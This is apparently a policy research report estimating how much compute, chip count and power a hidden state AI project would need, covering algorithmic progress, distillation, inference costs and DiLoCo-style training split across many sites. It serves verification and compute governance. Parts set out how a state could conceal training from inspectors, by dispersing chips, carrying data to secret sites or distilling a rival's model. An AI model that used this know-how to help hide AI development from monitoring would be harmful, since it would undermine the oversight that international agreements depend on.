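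The total of 3,360x is uncertain. Anson Ho, who led the work behind the 3x estimate, notes in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that the study extrapolates across about five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues found that changing the gap between the two exponents by a quarter moves the total to anywhere from 485x to 35,860x, even if the curves stay fixed at 10^16 FLOP, where they had data. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain in every variation they tried.

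They may even have undercounted such changes, because they assumed a constant 2x saving from mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two other studies, one with a saving of 7x for 10^22 FLOP and one with 20x for 10^20 FLOP. The estimates differ, but in both studies the saving keeps growing with compute.

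### Why a hidden project isn't small in this sense

A project with 10,000 H100e can get more than the 20x. At 40% of peak speed, 10,000 H100s perform about 3 × 10^25 FLOP in three months, which is more than 2,000 times the study's 2023 budget and roughly three billion times 10^16 FLOP.

The saving also depends on how capable the model has to be, not on how many chips its owner has. Suppose an old method needs 10^26 FLOP to reach some capability, and a new method is a thousand times more efficient at that level. Anyone who knows the new method then needs only 10^23 FLOP. Small developers gained less in the past because they could only train weak models on their budgets, and for weak models the new methods weren't much better than the old ones.

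Scale-dependence is more of a problem for the trend. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, imagines that transformers are N times as efficient as LSTMs at the scale of 2018 and 10N times as efficient at the scale of 2025, and that nobody improves the algorithms in between. He argues that Ho and colleagues' method would record an extra tenfold gain over those years because models had grown. But a hidden project that wanted to match a particular 2018 transformer would need as much compute in 2025 as it had in 2018.

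One commenter on Byrnes's post doubts that the method makes this error, because Ho and colleagues had models of various sizes from each year and could in principle separate the effect of size from the effect of time. But the commenter concedes that size and date were so closely correlated that the results are very noisy. Ho accepts that scaling up a few older inventions probably explains much of the measured progress.

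By Gundlach and colleagues' figures, the transformer cut the compute needed for a fixed, 2023-level capability by 352x, and everything else cut it by only about 10x. If all of that 10x came in the six years after 2017, that is about 1.5x a year, half the low rate of 3x. The catch-up estimates based on benchmark scores avoid Byrnes's problem because they hold capability fixed. They are also much higher, so something besides better pretraining designs must account for them.

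### How much of the progress is data

Byrnes thinks improvements to the learning algorithm, other than the transformer, have raised efficiency perhaps 10x since 2018, or about 30% a year. He attributes much of the remaining progress to better training data, distillation, and engineering that gets more work out of the same chips.

Byrnes checks this against nanochat, a small open project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It matches GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests, and costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2. Byrnes roughly breaks down that 600-fold drop: 6x from cheaper hardware, 5x from algorithms, 2.5x from engineering and 8x from data. Only the algorithms and the data reduce the number of operations, together by 40x in seven years, or about 1.7x a year. Patel and Han measured the best recipe and the best data together and got a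 similar figure of 1.57x a year, which is lower than their separate results for each would suggest.

The strongest reply to Byrnes is a comment titled *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*. It finds that the large training runs it lists from 2019 to 2025 used 30% to 55% of their chips' peak speed, with no clear upward trend, and concludes that engineering can't explain much of the progress. It also names many inventions that Gundlach and colleagues never tested, including several that DeepSeek uses. Byrnes accepted part of this and raised his estimate for algorithms from 3–5x to 10x. He now describes much of the engineering as work that developers must do just to keep growing clusters running efficiently. Gundlach replied that the untested inventions fall outside the study, which stops in mid-2023.

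Another commenter objects that Byrnes's efficiency figures leave out reasoning training, which lets a small model match a larger one. This omission matters more for a hidden project. Ho cites an estimate that reasoning training improved early reasoning models' scores on math and science tests as much as about 10x more training compute would have, although the models used more inference compute to answer.

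Byrnes takes his argument about data from Millidge (2025), *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*. If the argument is right, a hidden project benefits, because data is easy to move. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text, which is roughly 60 terabytes at about four bytes per token and would fit on a few hard drives. A state could copy the carefully cleaned training text from its declared project and carry it to the hidden site.

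However, the saving from cleaner data may shrink as models grow. Patel and Han suggest that bad text uses up the limited capacity of small models, while large models can absorb nearly everything and still learn what is useful. They measured their 12x gain from data at 10^19 FLOP, but a hidden project would train with about a million times more compute.

### How distillation works

To distill a model, a developer collects many questions or tasks. A stronger model, called the teacher, writes an answer to each one, usually with its reasoning. The developer can throw out answers that fail a check, such as math solutions with the wrong final number. A smaller model, called the student, then trains on what is left as it would on any other text, by predicting each next token.

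In the stricter, original form of distillation, the student learns to match the probabilities the teacher assigned to every possible next token. This gives the student more information per token, but the developer needs much closer access to the teacher than an ordinary customer gets.

Distilling a large model into a smaller one takes little new text. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), around 4 billion tokens were enough to distill DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, into several smaller models from the Qwen family. That is less than a three-thousandth of the text DeepSeek-V3 trained on. The smaller models did well on MATH, a set of competition problems, but less well on AIME, a harder math competition, and GPQA, a test of graduate-level science.

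| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Distillation cut the pretraining compute needed by orders of magnitude on the MATH benchmark but only several-fold on GPQA. Epoch AI guesses that the saving is several-fold across a broad range of skills, and would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep all the teacher's abilities. A hidden project with a narrow aim, such as finding flaws in one kind of military software, could therefore save much more than one trying to build a general-purpose AI researcher. The narrow project might still have to do its own reinforcement learning, since copying a teacher's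 reasoning doesn't seem to replace it fully.

A commenter on Byrnes's post argues that distillation is a one-time gain, because once everyone distills, small models improve only as fast as large ones. Byrnes answers that this is enough to keep compute needs falling, because a developer can distill a better teacher into a smaller student and still match last year's score. His answer is convincing, but it requires somebody to keep building better teachers. The declared projects could do that openly under an exposure agreement.

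Distillation also depends on access to the teacher model, and companies have not controlled that access very well so far. Anthropic has accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on the outputs of its Claude models, and Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have collected 100 billion tokens of these outputs. But a company can reserve its most powerful model for its own staff or a few customers. A state that is behind would then have to steal that model to distill from it.

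### What DeepSeek managed with few chips

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, is the usual example of a capable model trained with relatively little compute. Its full training took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) compares it with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well or slightly worse but took 30.84 million hours on H100s, about 11 times as many. A hidden project with 10,000 chips comparable to H800s could repeat the DeepSeek run in about 12 days.

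Better algorithms don't account for all of the 11x saving. DeepSeek didn't disclose what its training text contained, and its technical report, quoted in Willison's *DeepSeek_V3.pdf*, describes distilling reasoning ability from the R1 series into the model. The 2.788 million hours also exclude the experiments that led to the final design. Epoch AI finds that two other Chinese companies, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, still use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs.

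DeepSeek-V3 shows that a modest project can achieve gains that depend on scale. Sanderson and colleagues place the largest benefits of mixture-of-experts models above about 10^23 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model, used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP in training.

### Using methods and inventing them

A hidden project can make a lot of progress without inventing anything, because methods spread quickly. According to Epoch AI, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several companies followed OpenAI's first reasoning model within months, some with several times less training compute. These outsiders had to work out many of the details themselves, and they needed time to test ideas and run the training. A state with a leading AI company could give its hidden project that company's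 methods.

Copied ideas contributed more than invented ones in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small model, originally the size of the smallest GPT-2, to a fixed loss on eight H100s as fast as possible. METR (2026) classified all 77 records set between May 2024 and March 2026, a period in which the training time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. Ideas taken directly from papers or software libraries contributed 6.7x, ideas adapted from elsewhere 3.0x, and ideas invented in the contest 1.6x.

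A 31-fold gain in under two years far exceeds the other small-scale results, but part of it came from adopting methods that leading developers already used. METR cites two analyses that go back to the original GPT-2 of 2019. In both, the operations needed fell by only 1.6x to 1.7x a year. Some of the methods may also work only for models this small.

At least one invention from the contest, which uses just eight chips, did carry over to large models. Muon, a better rule for adjusting a model's parameters during training, appeared in the third record, and the developers of the large Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later adopted it.

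AI agents can also do some of the searching. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two coding agents spent two weeks on a version of the contest that mainly allows changes to how the model's parameters are adjusted and initialized. Their roughly 10,000 training runs used around 14,000 hours on H200 chips, which a project with 10,000 chips could supply in about an hour and a half. The agents cut the number of training steps by only 2%, from the human record of 2,990 to 2,930.

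Bigger inventions are harder to find with small experiments because they may look useless at that scale. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, gives the example of multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a transformer needs. Researchers tested it in 2019 mainly on models too small to run short of memory, so its value wasn't obvious until models grew. Josephson concludes that the most valuable advances have needed a lot of compute to develop and confirm. Tom Davidson, a researcher on AI progress, objects that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s.

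That reply makes invention look more feasible for a hidden project than Josephson's conclusion does. A project with 10,000 H100e could run dozens of such experiments at once, and one with 100,000 could run hundreds. But the experiments would leave fewer chips for training, and the project would be competing with much larger declared projects whose results it could probably copy instead.

### What a hidden project could count on

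A hidden project of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e that used only published algorithms and data could count on its compute needs falling by roughly 1.5x to 2x a year. The estimates from Gundlach and colleagues, Patel and Han, nanochat and the speedrun fall in or near that range. They cover only pretraining, mostly at very small scale, so the true figure could well be higher. At these rates, a hundredfold reduction would take 7 to 11 years.

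The project can save much more if it also has a strong teacher model and the declared project's recipes and data. Distillation could cut the compute needed several-fold immediately, and by more for a narrow task. Reasoning training adds savings that the pretraining studies don't count. With these advantages, assuming that the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability falls 3x a year looks cautious, and 10x looks plausible. A hundredfold reduction would take about four years at 3x and two years at 10x. The high rate of 60x a year is too doubtful for a government to plan around.

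A project with 100,000 H100e instead of 10,000 could start sooner, train a broader model and do more of its own reinforcement learning, but the requirement would not fall faster. The state with the best declared models has the most to gain from hiding a small project, because it controls both the teacher model and most of the unpublished methods.

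## From operations to chips and megawatts

Two formulas convert the operations a project needs into chips and power:

chips = training FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second per chip × utilization × seconds)

power = chips × all-in power per chip

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful work. It is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips. All-in power covers the chip plus its share of the server, network and cooling.

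### A training run of 10^27 FLOP

*How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) puts the largest training run known at the time, Grok 3's, at about 4 × 10^26 FLOP. A run of 10^27 FLOP would be 2.5 times as big. An H100 performs 10^15 FLOP per second at its peak, or 4 × 10^14 at 40% utilization. Over 100 days (8.64 million seconds), each chip therefore performs about 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP. Finishing the run in that time takes about 290,000 H100e, roughly a quarter of Colossus 2's capacity. The project would draw 290 MW at 1 kW per chip, or about 380 MW at 1.3 kW.

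Utilization is the least certain of these inputs. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario AI 2027, estimates that OpenAI could do a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP with 100,000 H100s in four months, which implies about 30% utilization. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15% to 35% for pretraining on H800s, which have slower memory and connections than H100s. At 15%, the example would take about 770,000 chips. Denain and Wu also count an H800 as about 1.5 times as fast when training with 8-bit numbers, which would reduce the 290,000 chips to about 190,000.

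The power per chip depends mainly on how old the chips are. An H100 alone draws about 700 watts, based on the efficiency in Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). Berg and Ho put a server with eight H100s at 10,200 watts, or 1,275 watts per chip, and add 10% for overhead such as cooling, which brings the total to 1.4 kW per chip. Newer chips do more per watt. The earlier figure for Colossus 2, 850 watts per H100e before cooling, would fall to about 630 if the site has the 1.5 million H100e reported in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. So 1 kW is a fair figure, perhaps a little high, for a project with recent chips, and 1.3 kW is reasonable for one with a stock of H100s.

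### Longer runs need fewer chips, up to a point

A project that can wait needs fewer chips, because the run takes about 29 million chip-days however the developer divides them up.

| Length of the 10^27 FLOP run | H100e needed | Power at 1 kW per H100e |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 965,000 | 965 MW |
| 100 days | 290,000 | 290 MW |
| 200 days | 145,000 | 145 MW |
| 1 year | 79,000 | 79 MW |
| 2 years | 40,000 | 40 MW |

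The projects in every row use the same total energy, about 700 gigawatt-hours. But the size of the power line and the cooling plant depends on power, so the slower projects are much less conspicuous on any given day, although the other side has more days to look for them.

Epoch AI finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020. A project that trains for a year instead of 100 days finishes 265 days later. If the trend continues, the largest runs by open projects will have grown about threefold in that time. With a two-year run, the delay is 630 days and the growth is about 16-fold. The delay matters a lot to a project that needs a lead over the other side, but less to one that only needs a fixed capability.

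Beyond a certain length, a longer run doesn't even save chips. A developer has to settle most of the method before the run starts, so a two-year run ends with a model built on two-year-old algorithms. If the compute needed falls by a factor of g every year, the run that meets a given deadline with the fewest chips lasts

1 ÷ ln(g) years

That is about 11 months at the low rate of 3x a year, five months at 10x and three months at 60x. If a run would take longer than this, delaying the start by a day reduces the operations needed by more than the chips would have performed that day.

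If algorithmic efficiency improves 10x a year, for example, a project with a deadline one year away could start immediately and run 79,000 H100e for the whole year. It could also wait about 200 days, until the requirement fell to 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP, and then finish in the remaining five months with 50,000 H100e. Having more time helps a small project a great deal, but at the faster rates of improvement, most of the benefit comes from waiting for better algorithms before starting.

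### Running 100,000 copies

For inference, the first formula becomes:

chips = (copies × tokens per second × 2 × active parameters) ÷ (peak FLOP per second per chip × utilization)

Active parameters are the ones a model uses to process a given token. The factor of 2 is there because each of them takes part in one multiplication and one addition.

A state might want to run 100,000 copies of a model with 100 billion active parameters, each generating 50 tokens per second, which Dean estimates is roughly four times human thinking speed. Together the copies would generate 5 million tokens per second. At 200 billion FLOP per token, that requires 10^18 FLOP per second. An H100 at 10% utilization supplies 10^14 FLOP per second, so the copies would need about 10,000 H100e and 10 MW of power.

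This is about a thirtieth of what the training run needs. The chips that trained the model in 100 days could then run 2.9 million copies of it. A state that trained its model openly and then moved the files to a secret site would have to hide 10 MW instead of 290 MW.

The energy comes to 2 joules per token, so a 1,000-token answer would use as much as a 1,000-watt microwave does in two seconds. This is consistent with Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, which reports that a chatbot query takes less energy than ten seconds of microwaving.

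Utilization is lower than in pretraining because a model writes one token at a time. For each new token the chips have to read the model's parameters from memory, and they can do the arithmetic much faster than they can read. Batching lets many requests share each reading. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works this out for Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open model with a trillion parameters, on a GB200 NVL72, an Nvidia rack that links 72 chips. The rack takes about 0.9 milliseconds to read all the parameters, whether it is serving one request or 800. With 8,000 tokens of input per request, the rack's total output keeps rising until it handles about 870 requests at once, at which point the arithmetic becomes the limit.

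Tests on Nvidia's newest rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, show how much batching matters. MLCommons, an industry body that benchmarks AI hardware, published them on November 23, 2026. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026), the system generated 48,929 tokens a second when it handled 1,536 requests at once. With five requests, the same class of system generated 804 tokens a second. Each of those five got its answer about five times faster, but total output was 98% lower. A project running 100,000 copies would always have plenty of requests to batch. A project that wanted a few very fast copies would use its chips inefficiently, but it wouldn't need many.

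### What else makes inference cheaper

Sparse models, such as mixture-of-experts models, have few active parameters for their size. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro has about 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active. The example would need about 4,900 H100e with that model instead of 10,000. Sparsity reduces the arithmetic but not the memory needed, since all 1.6 trillion parameters have to stay loaded. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, doesn't fit on a single server of Nvidia's B200 chips, and Quilici and colleagues found that H100-generation chips serve it poorly, partly because nobody has put much work into the software. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) therefore rates chips on their memory and connections as well as their FLOP per second. A hidden project with old chips would probably be worse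 at inference than its H100e total suggests.

Lower precision speeds up arithmetic and saves memory. The GB200's chips perform about 10^16 FLOP per second on 4-bit numbers, four times their 16-bit speed, and 4-bit parameters take up a quarter as much memory as 16-bit ones.

Caching is most useful for agents, models that carry out long tasks in many steps. At each step an agent submits nearly the same text as before, with a little added at the end. The server can store its intermediate results for the old text and process only the new. Quilici and colleagues tested this by replaying 393 recorded coding sessions. In their DeepSeek tests, the median request had 88,000 tokens of input and 413 of output. With 384 sessions running at once, a server of B300 chips already had 91% of the input in its fast memory.

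In speculative decoding, a small model predicts the next several tokens and a large model checks them all in a single pass, so the large model reads its parameters once for several tokens. Epoch AI estimates that this raises total output by 1.6x to 2x. The gain can be much larger when each user wants a fast response. *The State of Scaling LLM Inference (NV vs. AMD)* (2026), a summary of benchmark data, reports that a version in which the main model makes the predictions itself cuts the cost on GB300 chips from about $2.35 per million tokens to $0.11, at 150 tokens a second per user.

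The example's 10,000 H100e falls in the middle of a wide range of estimates. Epoch AI's totals imply that writing 5 million tokens a second with Kimi K2.6 would take about 12 Blackwell racks (2,200 H100e) if each request had 8,000 tokens of input, 40 racks (7,200 H100e) with 25,000 and 480 racks (86,000 H100e) with 128,000, counting each chip as 2.5 H100e. Kimi K2.6 has about a third of the example's active parameters. The highest figure is probably too high for agents, because Epoch AI's calculation includes processing the whole input again for every request, and caching would avoid most of that work.

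In a test reported in SemiAnalysis' *AI Inference Overview*, B200 chips used about 9% of their 16-bit peak while running DeepSeek V4 Pro, counting both input and output. This is close to the example's 10%. Each chip generated 255 tokens a second, at 75 tokens a second per user. At that rate, the 100,000 copies would need nearly 20,000 chips, or about 49,000 H100e. The simple formula gives a lower figure because it counts only output, while the test also had eight tokens of input for every token of output.

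Better connections between chips could close much of the gap. Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* (2026) cites a test in which a B200 generated 4.4 times as many tokens in a 72-chip rack as in an ordinary eight-chip server. If the same ratio held here, the 49,000 H100e would fall to about 11,000.

Inference software is also improving quickly. Wing VC describes an AMD chip that became 19 times faster on one model between February and May 2026 after three software changes, though a gain that large mostly reflects how poor the earlier software was. Nvidia's best software gain between the two latest rounds of MLPerf, the main industry benchmark, was 1.6x, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026). Over the longer term, *Price of Progress*, another paper by Gundlach and colleagues, estimates that inference efficiency improves about 3x a year after allowing for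 cheaper hardware, as quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. At that rate, the requirement for 10,000 H100e would fall to about 3,300 after a year.

### Experiments and reinforcement learning

The 290,000 H100e cover only the final training run, which is a small part of developing a model. Denain and Wu compared the cost of final runs with three companies' total spending on research and development compute. Final runs accounted for 9.6% of that spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at Z.ai (Zhipu AI) and 22.6% at MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, generating training data, and models the companies never released.

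If a hidden project had the same proportions, its total compute would be 4.4 to 10.4 times that of the final run. Spread over a year, that compute would require an average of 350,000 to 830,000 H100e for the 10^27 FLOP project, more than the final run needs for its 100 days. Denain and Wu warn that experiments use chips less efficiently, so their share of the FLOP is smaller than their share of the spending. Spending is the better measure of a project's footprint, because the project still has to obtain and house chips that sit idle.

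A project that follows others should be able to skip many of the experiments. MiniMax's higher share fits that idea, but Z.ai's doesn't. Excluding the training of its Hailuo video models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, which is a lower bound because the total still includes Hailuo's research costs. Three companies are too few to settle the question. A state with a large declared project can run the experiments there.

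Reinforcement learning makes the final run need more chips than the formula gives. The model spends much of this stage generating attempts at tasks, which is inference and so has low utilization. Denain and Wu assume utilization of 5% to 20% in their main text and 1% to 10% in their appendix. At 10%, each operation takes four times as much chip time as in the example. If half of the 10^27 FLOP went to reinforcement learning at that utilization, a 100-day run would need about 720,000 H100e.

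Dean estimates that in 2024 OpenAI pretrained on 100,000 H100s for four months and used the equivalent of another 100,000 for two and a half months of reinforcement learning. Scaling up reinforcement learning can still save compute overall if it lets the developer use a smaller model. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, this is why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5.

A state wouldn't have to put all these chips in one place. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that groups of around 5,000 chips could jointly carry out a large training run. The 290,000 H100e would make 58 such groups.

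### More efficient chips

Chips also improve, which reduces the power a project draws even if its algorithms stay the same. Epoch AI finds that the computation per watt of leading AI chips grows about 1.4x a year. The computing power of the largest data centers has doubled every seven months and their power capacity every ten, so their computation per watt has risen at almost the same rate, 1.43x a year. After three years of improvement at 1.4x a year, chips providing 290,000 H100e would draw about 106 MW instead of 290 MW.

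Dean's April 2025 figures for individual chips show slower improvement. The table applies them to the 10^27 FLOP example, and the Rubin row is a forecast.

| Nvidia chip | Main years of use | Chips needed | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 2023–2024 | 290,000 | 290 MW |
| B200 | 2025–2026 | 116,000 | 197 MW |
| Rubin | 2027–2028 | 48,000 | 159 MW |

The table uses 16-bit speeds, and recent chips have gained more at lower precision, so it probably understates the saving for a developer that can train with 8-bit or 4-bit numbers. Upgrading from the H100 to Rubin also reduces the number of chips the project has to obtain and install by a factor of six.

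Nvidia advertises far bigger gains for inference. On work that needs fast responses, it claims up to 50x more output per megawatt for the GB300 than for the H100's generation (TechBriefly, 2026). *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) gives Nvidia's own measurement of up to another 30x from the GB300 to Vera Rubin, on coding agents. The two figures can't be multiplied, because each is a best case on a different kind of work. HardverFokusz.hu reports that Vera Rubin was 95% faster than the GB300 on MLPerf. Quilici and colleagues found the B300 12 times better than the H100 per dollar on one model, while Nvidia advertises a 35-fold cut in cost per token from the H100's generation to the GB300.

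An average across all the chips in use is probably more informative than any of these comparisons. Li finds in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6x while its 8-bit computing power grew 2.6x. The average chip therefore became about 1.8x better at running agents per unit of computing power, largely because newer chips have better memory and connections.

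A hidden project gets these savings only if it can obtain new chips. Unlike better algorithms, which can be copied from a disk, 48,000 Rubin chips have to come from a factory, and the other side may be monitoring sales. A project that set aside 290,000 H100s before an agreement began would still need about 380 MW to run all of them three years later.

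## Splitting one project across many small sites

A state could divide the 290,000 H100e in the 10^27 FLOP example among dozens of buildings, each far smaller than Colossus 2. Chips training the same model have to exchange enormous amounts of data, which used to be the main obstacle. Researchers have now cut this enough for distant sites to train a model together over ordinary internet connections. But the model then learns less from the same computation, and the other side has more sites it could find.

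### Why ordinary training needs fast links

In each step of training, the chips process a batch of text and work out how to change every parameter so that the model would have predicted that text a little better. This list of changes, with one number for each parameter, is called the gradient. If several groups of chips share the work, each group processes part of the batch and gets a slightly different gradient. The groups have to average their gradients before the next step, or their copies of the model will diverge.

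Developers also have to split a large model itself across many chips, which exchange intermediate results during every training step. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the chips update each other several times a second. *Agora* (2026), a paper on training over the internet, notes that without careful design, these exchanges limit training speed, rather than the arithmetic.

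Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates how long it would take to train a model like DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, over home internet connections. At 32 bits per number, one gradient takes up about 2.7 terabytes. A connection that uploads 60 megabits per second would need eight days to exchange it. The training run had about 235,000 updates, so it would take around 5,000 years. By comparison, links inside a modern data center carry 400 gigabits per second or more (Rahman, 2026, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*).

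A rich developer can buy fast links between sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt project at 23 sites joined by 4,800 km of dedicated fiber. Each link would carry 30 times as much data as a large transatlantic cable. The network would add less than 1% to the cost of building the data centers and at most 5% to the training time. Companies still prefer a single campus when they can get enough power for it, because it is simpler to run and needs fewer permits. This kind of dispersal doesn't help a hidden project much, because each site in the sketch draws at least 300 MW and the project would need crews to lay the cable.

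### How DiLoCo works

*DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023), short for distributed low-communication training, proposed letting each site train on its own for long stretches. Every site begins a round with the same copy of the model and its own share of the training text. It takes H ordinary training steps, perhaps 500, without contacting the others, then sends out the differences between its new parameters and the ones it started with. The sites average these differences, use the average to update the shared model, and start the next round from the result.

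For M sites, the update is

Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ_old − θ_m)

θ_new = θ_old − η × Δ

Here θ_old is the shared model's parameters at the start of the round, θ_m is the parameters at site m after its H steps, Σ adds up the differences from all the sites, and η sets how far the shared model moves. Suppose a parameter starts at 2.00 and two sites move it to 1.90 and 1.94. The differences are 0.10 and 0.06, which average 0.08, so if η is 1 the new value is 1.92. Douillard and colleagues got better results by adding momentum, which carries part of the movement from earlier rounds into the new one.

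The sites exchange data once every H steps instead of at every step, so traffic falls by a factor of H. In the original experiments, eight groups of chips with H = 500 did slightly better than ordinary training on the same amount of text. Waiting longer between exchanges does some harm, and perplexity (the exponential of the pretraining loss) was 2.9% higher with H = 1,000 than with H = 50. These tests used tiny models, with at most 400 million parameters.

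Later versions also shrink each exchange. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a site sends only the 64 largest changes out of every 4,096, rounds each one to 2 bits, and carries what it left out over to later exchanges. This makes an exchange about 146 times smaller. For a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, an exchange would shrink from 2.7 terabytes to about 18 gigabytes.

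Another weakness of plain DiLoCo is that one slow or broken site can hold up all the others. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* also tries to fix this. Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) tries to solve it by letting each site send pieces of its model to a central server at its own pace. The server merges whatever has arrived.

### The largest runs so far

As of May 2026, the largest published run of this kind trained Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model, on 1.1 trillion tokens. Up to 20 participants contributed at a time, each with at least eight B200 chips. Each round had 20 minutes of training and about 70 seconds of communication, so the chips spent 94.5% of their time computing. The chips that trained INTELLECT-1, an earlier 10-billion-parameter model, spent 82.1% of their time computing.

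On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Covenant-72B scored 67.1%, against 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in the ordinary way on nearly twice as much text. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, Covenant-72B scored 80.6% and Llama 2 scored 84.3%. That is a good result for the method, but Llama 2 came out in 2023, and *ImportAI 449*, an issue of the Import AI newsletter, also compares Covenant-72B to models from 2023 or 2024. Training Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, a two-thousandth of the 10^27 FLOP example.

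Google has tested its version on smaller models over faster links. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that the company trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. In a simulation with eight data centers, the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second, while ordinary training needed 198. Models trained with it averaged 64.1% on a set of benchmarks, compared with 64.4% for ordinary training.

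The AI company Macrocosmos reached 100 billion parameters by splitting the model across chips, so that each chip holds only some of its layers. Cruz reports in *Orion-100B* that 48 A100 chips in five American data centers trained at about 65% of the speed of chips in one place. The company stopped the run after two days and 1.1 billion tokens, a thousandth of what Covenant-72B trained on. The run was a test of the network and didn't produce a useful model.

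Besides leaving chips waiting, splitting a project across sites makes training less efficient. Sites that train separately change the model in slightly different ways, and averaging their versions loses some of what each has learned. Epoch AI, using data from *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), estimates that a project split across eight sites needs 1.5 times as much training compute as a project at one site to get the same model. Extending that trend to 10,000 sites gives a factor of six.

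Google's results look better than this, with almost no loss at eight sites. Both results could be right, because a 1.5-fold difference in compute may barely change a benchmark average. According to Rahman, the loss also seems to shrink as models grow. But Rahman's model of the penalty relies on experiments with at most 16 sites and 16 billion parameters, so nobody really knows how large the penalty would be for a frontier model at 50 sites.

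Most of these efforts come from small companies and volunteers, who have to cope with mismatched chips and participants they can't trust. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) treats them separately from large companies linking their own clusters. A state would be closer to the large companies. Epoch AI doubts that volunteer networks will catch up with the frontier this decade, mainly because they can't gather enough chips. That forecast is weak evidence about a state that already has the chips.

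### Inference and reinforcement learning

Inference is much easier to split than pretraining because copies of a model don't need to exchange gradients. A site needs one complete copy of the model and enough memory to run it. It receives questions and sends back text, which takes up about four bytes per token, or 4 kilobytes for a 1,000-token answer. Even the 100,000 copies in the earlier example, writing a combined 5 million tokens a second, would produce only 160 megabits of text per second, which a good home connection could carry.

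Generating data for reinforcement learning is mostly inference too. Many sites can run the model on tasks and send its attempts to one central site, which scores them and updates the model. The other sites need a new copy occasionally, but they can work with one that is a few updates old. The company Prime Intellect collected attempts from more than 800 machines this way to train INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model. Generating the attempts took four times as much compute as the training.

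Splitting a project across many sites gets easier as more of its compute goes to reinforcement learning. Experiments probably split well too, since many are separate small runs that each fit at one site. The final pretraining run is the hard part to split, but it uses only a fraction of a developer's total compute.

As a safeguard, Scher and Thiergart would limit the links out of a group of chips so that they can carry text answers but not gradient updates from training. The better DiLoCo compresses those updates, the tighter the limit has to be.

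### How many sites the example would need

A site with 5,000 H100s draws about 6 MW, which Scher and Thiergart compare to the power use of around 5,500 American homes. The 10^27 FLOP run would need 58 such sites for 100 days if splitting it across sites did not slow it down.

Splitting a project across many small sites probably makes it less efficient. If the loss grows as Epoch AI's extrapolation suggests, the project needs more chips to make up for it, and the extra sites for those chips increase the loss again. The total settles at about 155 sites, with 775,000 chips drawing 930 MW, nearly as much power as Colossus 2 supplies to its computing hardware. A project that took a year would need only 16 sites without the loss and about 31 with it.

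Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic about the technique. They imagine 100,000 H100s spread across 20 sites costing 30% more than a single data center, which a government could easily afford. But their 30% is an illustration, and based on Epoch AI's trend, 20 sites would need about 80% more compute.

### What dispersal costs

Rahman estimates that a training run of 10^25 FLOP costs about three times as much over ordinary internet connections as in a single data center. A project that disperses its training has to buy extra chips, and the other side can track chips from the factory more easily than any other part of an AI project. Rahman therefore considers a register of chips especially effective against dispersed training.

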